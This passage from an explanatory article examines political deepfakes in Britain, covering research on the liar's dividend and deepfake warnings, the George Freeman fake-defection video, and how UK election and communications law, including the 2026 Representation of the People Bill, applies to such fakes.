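The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron introduced the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage liars gain when people know that real footage could be fake. Chowdhury told the Big Issue in 2019 that he could easily imagine people dismissing things as deepfakes, much as Donald Trump dismissed things as fake news. Just over a year later, Trump posted a video in which he conceded the 2020 election, and some of his supporters wrongly suggested it was a deepfake.

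People can make the same mistake without a political motive. Ternovski and colleagues describe a Pennsylvania case in which police accused a woman of making a deepfake of teenage cheerleaders vaping. Forensic experts found no evidence of manipulation, and the arresting officer said he had relied on his "naked eye".

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025), in *The Liar’s Dividend*, ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 Americans to test whether politicians can benefit from deliberately calling true stories fake. They proposed that a false denial might make voters unsure what was true, or rally a politician's core supporters against the accusers. According to Williamson, in *How politicians’ claims of “fake news” undermine political accountability*, a politician in a scandal kept more support by falsely calling the story fake than by apologising or staying silent. This worked with voters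 of different parties, but less well when there was video of the wrongdoing. The researchers also found that a fact-check could eliminate the gain.

So the liar's dividend is real for written reports but weaker for video, the medium Chowdhury was worried about. Denials of real video may become more effective as people get used to convincing fakes. A warning deepfake could plausibly speed this up, since a denial works better on people who already think the footage might be fake. None of these researchers tested this, which would require showing people a warning deepfake, then real footage of a scandal, then the politician's denial.

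### Labels, lessons and lasting impressions

Newer experiments have had more encouraging results for labels on particular clips than for general warnings. In *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker*, Tenhundfeld, Weber and colleagues (2024) showed 204 people in the United States about fifty short clips of Joe Biden, each labelled "actual video" or "deepfake". Participants later correctly identified 93.8% of the deepfakes and 84.2% of the real clips from memory. The labels worked well, but people were still more likely to misremember a real clip as fake than a deepfake as real.

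Knowing that a video is fake doesn't always cancel its effect, though. In the experiments behind *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, participants judged whether a man was guilty of a crime, and the deepfake still influenced people who had been told it was fake. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* describes an attempt to strengthen such warnings. In its second experiment, with 1,250 people in the UK, a voiceover introduced the witness in a deepfake as either a respected local doctor or somebody unreliable. Undermining the witness did not make the warning more effective.

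Reputations may be especially hard to repair after a deepfake. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* reports experiments in the United States and the Netherlands that used deepfakes of politicians making radical right-wing statements. Fact-checks reduced belief in the videos but not the harm to the politicians' reputations, and media literacy warnings had almost no effect. The Johnson video probably carries little risk of such harm, since endorsing a rival is odd but not disgraceful and the German experiment found no change in his ratings.

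*An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* gives more support to a reveal. A first-year student made political deepfakes with free or easily available online tools. Among 443 participants, the deepfakes planted false memories of scandals and in some cases cut voting intention by up to 20%. A follow-up with 300 people found no lasting change in their beliefs or memories after a debriefing. But a debriefing is a direct explanation from researchers to someone who has agreed to take part, and a few lines of confession at the end of a shared video give the viewer much less.

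Teaching people what to look for may also work better than telling them to worry. A researcher writing in The Conway Daily Sun reported that written information and interactive games both made people better at spotting political deepfakes. Ternovski's notice only mentioned that deepfakes existed, which may be why people learned nothing from it. The two British videos were more like that notice than a lesson. Chowdhury advised examining the edges of the face, but he did so in an interview that few viewers of the clips would have found.

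Ministers have received similar advice. Experts at a March 2024 meeting concluded that media literacy builds resilience to disinformation but that awareness of deepfakes can cause confusion and distrust, according to the Government Office for Science's *Deepfakes and media literacy* (2025). The point about distrust isn't fully independent of Chadwick's research, because he was one of the experts and the notes cite his Obama experiment as evidence for it.

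### Widely feared, rarely remembered

By 2024 the warnings had reached people. A few weeks before that year's general election, Sippy, Enock and colleagues surveyed 1,403 UK adults for the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. *Behind the Deepfake* (2024) reports that 90.4% were somewhat or very concerned about the spread of deepfakes, and 87.4% were concerned about the effect on elections.

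Far fewer people remembered seeing the political deepfakes that had caused the alarm. The researchers gave people a list of six that had circulated in Britain and asked which they had seen. Because such memories are unreliable, the list also included five deepfakes the researchers had invented, such as a video of David Cameron withdrawing support for Ukraine. Anyone who remembered one of these was mistaken or guessing. On average, 9.1% of people said they had seen a given real deepfake and 3.5% said the same of an invented one. Subtracting the false memories leaves about 5.7%, after rounding.

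That figure is an average for each deepfake, so the share of people who had seen at least one of the six could be higher. Asked more generally, 34.1% said they had come across a deepfake of a politician, but that question had no invented examples that could be used to correct the result. The list did not include the Johnson and Corbyn videos, so the survey did not measure how many people remembered them.

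A single fake could matter in a close election, so the gap between concern and recall does not prove that the concern was foolish. But deepfakes may differ less from other fakes than the warnings implied. Barari, Lucas and Munger found in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* that people believed deepfakes about as often as they believed the same kind of falsehood in text or audio. Their experiments had 5,724 participants, according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*.

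About 70% of the people in the Turing survey still trusted online audio and video to be genuine, most of them "somewhat", so years of alarm had not made the British doubt everything. Only 17.4% thought they could spot a deepfake, and a recent test suggests that this low confidence is justified. Which?'s *Ultra realistic deepfakes herald the next generation of scams* reports that 514 UK adults each judged three videos, and 70% got at least one wrong. In the full results, people were right about 64% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

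### Two people watch Boris Johnson

Suppose someone sees only Johnson's endorsement, perhaps in a cut copy or a repost like the one Computer Weekly complained about. The German experiment suggests a roughly four in ten chance that they would suspect a fake without prompting. A British viewer would probably do better, because most of the Germans who gave a reason pointed to what Johnson was saying, and a British viewer would have known how absurd it was. The Obama experiment suggests that many of the rest would be unsure and only a minority would believe it. Their opinion of Johnson would probably stay much the same.

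Someone who watches to the end is about eight or nine percentage points less likely to be left unsure, if the reveal works as well as Peele's did. It may well be less effective, because Peele appeared on screen beside the fake Obama, so viewers could see how the trick worked. The fake Johnson keeps the same face and voice and starts talking about the Cyclops.

Someone who follows the reveal also hears a general warning about deepfakes, and Ternovski's results suggest that this could make them doubt the next real clip of a politician a little more. This is the weakest point in the inference, because Ternovski's participants read their warning directly above the video they were judging, while someone on Twitter in 2019 might not have seen another political clip for hours. The reveal also identifies a particular video as fake, as a label does, and Tenhundfeld's participants mostly distinguished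 labelled fakes from real clips.

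## Did political deepfakes arrive in Britain, and did the law change?

The Conservatives made the most notorious fake of the 2019 campaign with ordinary video editing, a week before the Johnson and Corbyn videos came out. Keir Starmer, then Labour's Brexit spokesman, had appeared on ITV's *Good Morning Britain*, where Piers Morgan asked why the European Union would give Labour a good deal if it knew the party might campaign against it. Starmer answered at once. In the version the Conservatives posted online, he stares ahead in silence, as if he had no answer. James Cleverly, the Conservative chairman, defended the clip as light-hearted.

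This was a shallowfake, which had advantages over a deepfake for a campaign. The party had it online within a day or so, whereas Future Advocacy and Posters had spent months on their deepfakes. The pictures were all genuine, so software trained to find generated faces would not have flagged them. No regulator could order the party to take the clip down, because no British body polices the truth of ordinary political claims.

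### Fake voices before fake faces

Deepfakes intended to damage British politicians became a public issue about four years after the warning, and the first well-known ones were audio clips. On 8 October 2023, as Labour's annual conference opened, an account on X (formerly Twitter) posted audio in which Starmer, by then party leader, seemed to swear at his staff. In another clip a month later, Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, seemed to belittle Remembrance weekend and say that a pro-Palestinian march should take priority. Khan told the BBC that the clip had almost caused serious disorder. The Metropolitan Police reviewed it and decided that nobody had committed an offence.

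The general election followed on 4 July 2024. During the campaign the BBC found a small group of X accounts spreading doctored clips, including one in which Labour's Wes Streeting seemed to call his colleague Diane Abbott a "silly woman". Other clips were simply jokes, such as a popular series in which Nigel Farage, the leader of Reform UK, played the computer game Minecraft.

The Alan Turing Institute counted 16 cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes that went viral during the campaign and found no sign that they had changed the result. Labour won a majority of more than 170 seats, so the result would have been hard to change. The count of viral posts leaves out what people shared in private messages. The researchers were more worried about indirect harm, such as abuse of the people depicted and confusion over what was real. For example, Mark Matlock, a Reform UK candidate in south London,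 had to assure reporters that he was a real person after people mistook his heavily edited campaign photograph for an AI-generated image.

In 2019 Chowdhury urged people to plan for what deepfakes might do in five or ten years. They arrived a little sooner than that, but did much less damage to the 2024 election than the warnings had suggested.

### George Freeman appears to change sides

The closest British parallel to the 2019 videos appeared in October 2025. A fake video appeared to show George Freeman, the Conservative MP for Mid Norfolk and a former technology minister, announcing that he was "crossing the floor to join Reform UK" after 14 years as a Conservative MP, although he had served for 15. Like the fake Johnson video, it showed a politician in his own office and usual clothes, helping his rivals.

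The method was similar too. In *Video of George Freeman MP announcing defection to Reform UK is fake*, Full Fact matched the outfit and background to a coronavirus update that Freeman had put on YouTube in April 2020, months before Reform UK adopted its present name. Somebody had changed the mouth in the old footage. The voice was stiff and unnaturally even, so software had probably produced it, though Full Fact could not rule out an impersonator. If it was software, the video did not require an impersonator like Darren Altman.

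The fake defection was also far easier to believe than the 2019 endorsements. A month earlier, Danny Kruger had become the first sitting Conservative MP to defect to Reform, and people were wondering who would be next. The Observer's *Deepfakes are undermining faith in politics* (2026) reports that friends and colleagues bombarded Freeman with messages accusing him of betrayal, so the video fooled some people who knew him.

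The anonymous creator of this video denied supporting Reform and claimed to have made it to show that "people are incapable of distinguishing fact from fiction", according to White (2025), in *Norfolk Tory MP told fake video is not a crime*. Future Advocacy could have said much the same about its 2019 videos. Nobody can check whether the anonymous creator meant to warn people or deceive them, and someone whose video the police are investigating has an obvious reason to claim good motives. Unlike the 2019 videos, this one did not reveal that it was fake, and no organisation put its name to it. Any viewers who learned that it was fake did so from Freeman and the fact-checkers.

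Freeman complained to Meta, the owner of Facebook, which told him that the video broke none of its guidelines. He told PoliticsHome that he was "pretty shocked". He also went to the police. Norfolk Constabulary recorded a crime and investigated it as a possible false communications offence, then concluded that the circumstances did "not meet the legal criteria for a crime". (Some later reports name the Metropolitan Police, but the statement came from the Norfolk force.)

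Freeman's own account is slightly different. He told MPs that the police and the Crown Prosecution Service encouraged him to bring a test case, according to the speech from Hansard, the official record of debates, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Representation of the People Bill* (2026). He said he would have had to argue that he was suffering psychological damage, and he was not going to tell his constituents that he "cannot take a joke". Both accounts could be true if the police were interested at first and later found the evidence insufficient.

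### Was he the first?

In that speech, Freeman described himself as "I think, the first parliamentary victim of an AI deepfake video attack". In a PoliticsHome article, he dropped "I think" and "video" and called himself the first MP to be the target of "a deepfake political disinformation attack". The claim was shorter still in the headline, *As the first MP to be deepfaked*.

The headline is wrong, because Channel 4 News reported in July 2024 on a website that carried fake sexual images, some of them AI-generated, of dozens of British women politicians, including several MPs. The article's claim is also wrong if the recording of Starmer swearing was a deepfake, because Starmer was an MP in October 2023. Full Fact calls that clip a suspected deepfake and says there is no evidence that it was real.

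Freeman may well have been, as he told the Commons, the first sitting MP to appear in a deepfake video that passed off a false political announcement as real, though an earlier clip of an obscure backbencher could easily have escaped notice. The Johnson and Corbyn videos are a poor counterexample because Parliament had dissolved six days before they came out, so neither man was technically an MP, and the makers were not trying to mislead anyone for long. Parliament had also dissolved before Streeting's clip appeared, so he was not technically an MP either.

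### Would the law reach a fake endorsement?

In May 2024, two months before the general election, a peer asked the government to close what he called the deepfake gap in the law. Viscount Camrose, then a minister, replied that several offences "already address the use of deepfakes to malignly influence elections". According to Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 8th May 2024* (2024), he named foreign interference, false communications, and offences under the Representation of the People Act.

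Norfolk police considered the false communications offence in the Online Safety Act 2023. The sender must know that the information is false, intend it to cause "non-trivial psychological or physical harm" to a likely audience, and have no reasonable excuse. Actual harm isn't required, although proof of it might help to show intent. Someone who fakes an endorsement usually wants to change votes or embarrass a party, and neither is psychological or physical harm. A satirist or a campaigner like Posters would be at even less risk of conviction, since they don't intend harm and could argue that they had a reasonable excuse. The offence could cover a deepfake meant to send a mob to somebody's house.

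An older offence of malicious communications covers messages that are indecent or grossly offensive and meant to cause distress. A video of a politician politely endorsing a rival is neither indecent nor grossly offensive. Mortimer (2026) reports in *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians* that nobody appears to have been prosecuted for this offence over a political deepfake.

Foreign interference is a much more serious crime, and it could cover a fake endorsement. The National Security Act 2023 made it an offence to use misrepresentation on behalf of a foreign power to interfere with British politics, including how people vote. Someone who made a 30-second clip on the orders of a foreign intelligence service could therefore go to prison, even though the same clip could be legal if they had made it on their own initiative.

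The election offence Camrose meant is probably section 106 of the Representation of the People Act 1983. It bans false statements of fact about a candidate's personal character or conduct, made to affect the result of an election. Full Fact's *Second reading briefing* points out that Parliament wrote it for printed leaflets, and that it is unclear whether a deepfake would count as a false statement. The Electoral Commission, which regulates British elections, has asked for the offence to cover manipulated material explicitly, as has a conference on candidates' security convened by the Speaker of the Commons.

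Even with that change, a fake endorsement might fall outside section 106. Courts have distinguished between a candidate's personal character and their politics, and the claim that Johnson preferred Corbyn as prime minister is about politics. A prosecutor could argue that it made him look treacherous, but the argument would be weak. Future Advocacy would have had another defence, because it released both videos to warn people rather than to help either candidate. Section 106 could not have helped Freeman, because he was not standing in an election when his video appeared.

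A less well-known part of section 106 bans anyone from knowingly publishing a false claim that a candidate has withdrawn, if the purpose is to help another candidate. This ban would come much closer to covering a deepfake from Ireland's 2025 presidential election, in which Catherine Connolly, who went on to win, seemed to say that she had left the race and that the vote was cancelled. British law also forbids deceiving voters about how an election is being run. So the law is probably strongest against the fakes that could do the most damage on polling day, but it mostly doesn't cover fake opinions.

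### Labels, libel and sexual images

Since November 2023, much online campaign material has had to carry an imprint, a line naming its promoter and anyone on whose behalf it was promoted. The rule covers paid political adverts from anybody, but unpaid posts only from parties, candidates, registered campaigners and a few others. Future Advocacy's tweets would therefore probably not have needed an imprint unless the think tank had registered as a campaigner. The rule has no exemption for satire. An imprint identifies a video's source but doesn't show whether the video has been altered, and parties and candidates have no legal duty to label AI-made material.

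Defamation is a civil matter, so a politician who wants to sue has to find the video's maker and pay for the lawsuit. The politician must show that the video has caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to their reputation. Being thought to have joined another lawful political party doesn't obviously do that, although a politician could argue that a fake defection made them look like a liar.

The best legal guide for an educational deepfake is a 1995 case against the News of the World. The newspaper had printed pictures that put the faces of two actors from the soap opera *Neighbours* on the bodies of people having sex. The text explained that the pictures came from a computer game and that the actors had not agreed to them. The actors sued and lost. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that judges must consider an article as a whole, even though some readers look only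 at the headline and pictures. By that reasoning, the reveal would have protected Future Advocacy, but not somebody who cut it off and posted the rest.

The law on sexual deepfakes has changed far more. Sharing them without consent is now a crime, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to create one of an adult or to ask someone else to do so. According to Parallel Parliament's *Data Use and Access Bill* (2025), MPs added a defence of reasonable excuse to both offences, and the minister insisted that this was not a "get-out clause". Westminster Brief's *Crime and Policing Bill* reports that the government then moved to criminalise making, adapting or supplying nudification tools, which use AI to produce fake intimate images of real people. None of these measures would apply to the Johnson and Corbyn deepfakes, which were not sexual, but they partly address Prospect's complaint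 in 2019 that the women in pornographic deepfakes deserved more attention than politicians.

### The elections bill

The government had an obvious chance to deal with political deepfakes in February 2026, when it introduced the Representation of the People Bill. The bill would lower the voting age to 16 and tighten the rules on political donations, but Full Fact found nothing in it about deepfakes. Starmer, who was prime minister when the bill began, had said he was "very worried" about misinformation in future elections and had himself been the subject of a suspected deepfake.

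The charity Full Fact asked the government to state whether the existing election offences applied to AI-generated material, and to amend them if they did not. It also wanted a label on any campaign material that manipulated a politician's voice or image, with civil penalties for campaigners who left it off. Neither change would have banned political deepfakes, and Full Fact asked Parliament to protect satire and parody.

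At the bill's second reading on 2 March, the first full debate in the Commons, Freeman supported amendments that the Labour MP Emily Darlington was preparing against political disinformation. He also defended humour and satire, and called for a law to protect everyone's identity, not just politicians'. The minister Samantha Dixon said that the Online Safety Act already required platforms to remove illegal content, but that the issue "needs to be addressed more forcefully", according to Parallel Parliament's *All 7 Samantha Dixon contributions to the Representation of the People Bill*. That requirement didn't cover a video like Freeman's, which the police had found to be legal.

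Later in March, Chris Morris, Full Fact's chief executive, told MPs that the bill fell "significantly short of its original aims", though Full Fact (2026) gave it some credit for extending the imprint rules and strengthening the Electoral Commission's enforcement powers. The Commons finished with the bill on 2 September, and it reached the Lords the next day (UK Parliament, *Representation of the People Bill*, 2026).

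### The Lords, 30 November 2026

In the Lords, several peers called for a ban on AI-generated fake video and audio of politicians and candidates. Ayesha Hazarika, a Labour peer, cited the Connolly video from Ireland, which showed that a fake could interfere with the vote itself, and the Freeman video from Britain, which showed that a politician might have no remedy afterwards. Full Fact had argued that a correction in the last days of a campaign may never reach the people who saw the fake.

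Both of Hazarika's examples were from 2025. The Johnson and Corbyn videos do not appear in Full Fact's briefing or Freeman's speech either. Parliament has passed laws on deepfakes since Future Advocacy asked for them, but the timing is not evidence that the campaign influenced them.

Mortimer reports that the government refused the ban on the grounds that there was no "reliable" way to tell whether something was made with AI. This is a good objection to some rules, such as making platforms remove every political deepfake automatically, because they would miss many and take down real footage by mistake. It is weaker against a criminal offence, where a court would look at one video at a time with evidence from the person in it. Full Fact worked out what had happened to Freeman's face by finding the original on YouTube. But some fakes, particularly audio ones, leave no such trail. A politician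 embarrassed by a genuine recording could also tell the police it was a deepfake, so a ban might help to suppress the truth, at least until the investigation was over.

The Electoral Commission has been testing software that flags possible deepfakes for staff to review, so the method does not depend on perfect detection. During the local elections of May 2026, the software analysed about three million posts and flagged 147. Staff judged ten of these to be "really quite misleading" and referred them to social media companies or the police. Vijay Rangarajan, the Commission's chief executive, gave these figures at a Conservative conference event covered by Ball (2026) in *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours*.

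The software thus narrowed the posts to about one in 20,000, and roughly one in fifteen of those was bad enough to refer. A small team could manage this, but the figures do not show how many deepfakes the software missed. Rangarajan said the ten posts had no great effect. In a real campaign, the Commission hopes to alert the candidate within three hours of a fake appearing, about the time one takes to go viral. It leaves the response to the candidate and doesn't try to catch the maker first, because that usually takes weeks or months. Rangarajan was not convinced that the Commission was the right body to monitor social media on a large scale.

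Ministers could still change their minds on the bill. In late November, the Lords committee stage had weeks to run and the government had tabled almost 300 amendments, according to *Loose ends* (Picton and Hawley, 2026). Peers seldom force votes at that stage and can bring proposals back at the next one, after which the Commons must consider any changes. An amendment from Lord Doyle would extend the ban on television and radio political adverts to online video and audio. This would partly meet Posters's 2019 demand, but peers had not yet considered it on 24 November, when UK Parliament's *Lord Doyle's amendment, After Clause 73* listed it without a decision. The amendment applies only to adverts, so it would not cover a deepfake that someone posted for free.

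### My likeness, my consent

The Labour MP Dawn Butler wants a law based on consent rather than elections. Her Artificial Intelligence (Consent and Misuse) Bill, described in *Dawn Butler MP* (Butler, 2026), would require a person's permission before anyone generated their likeness with AI. Victims could sue, people who made or spread unauthorised likenesses could face prosecution, and AI companies would have to deal with misuse of their tools. Freeman has called for something similar and points to Denmark, which has proposed using copyright law to give people stronger rights over their likeness.

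Bills from backbenchers rarely become law without the government's support, and Butler has asked ministers to adopt hers. Her article doesn't mention an exception for satire or education. Without one, her bill would more clearly apply to the Johnson and Corbyn videos than any current law does. If neither man had agreed to appear, the makers' intentions and the confession at the end would make no difference.
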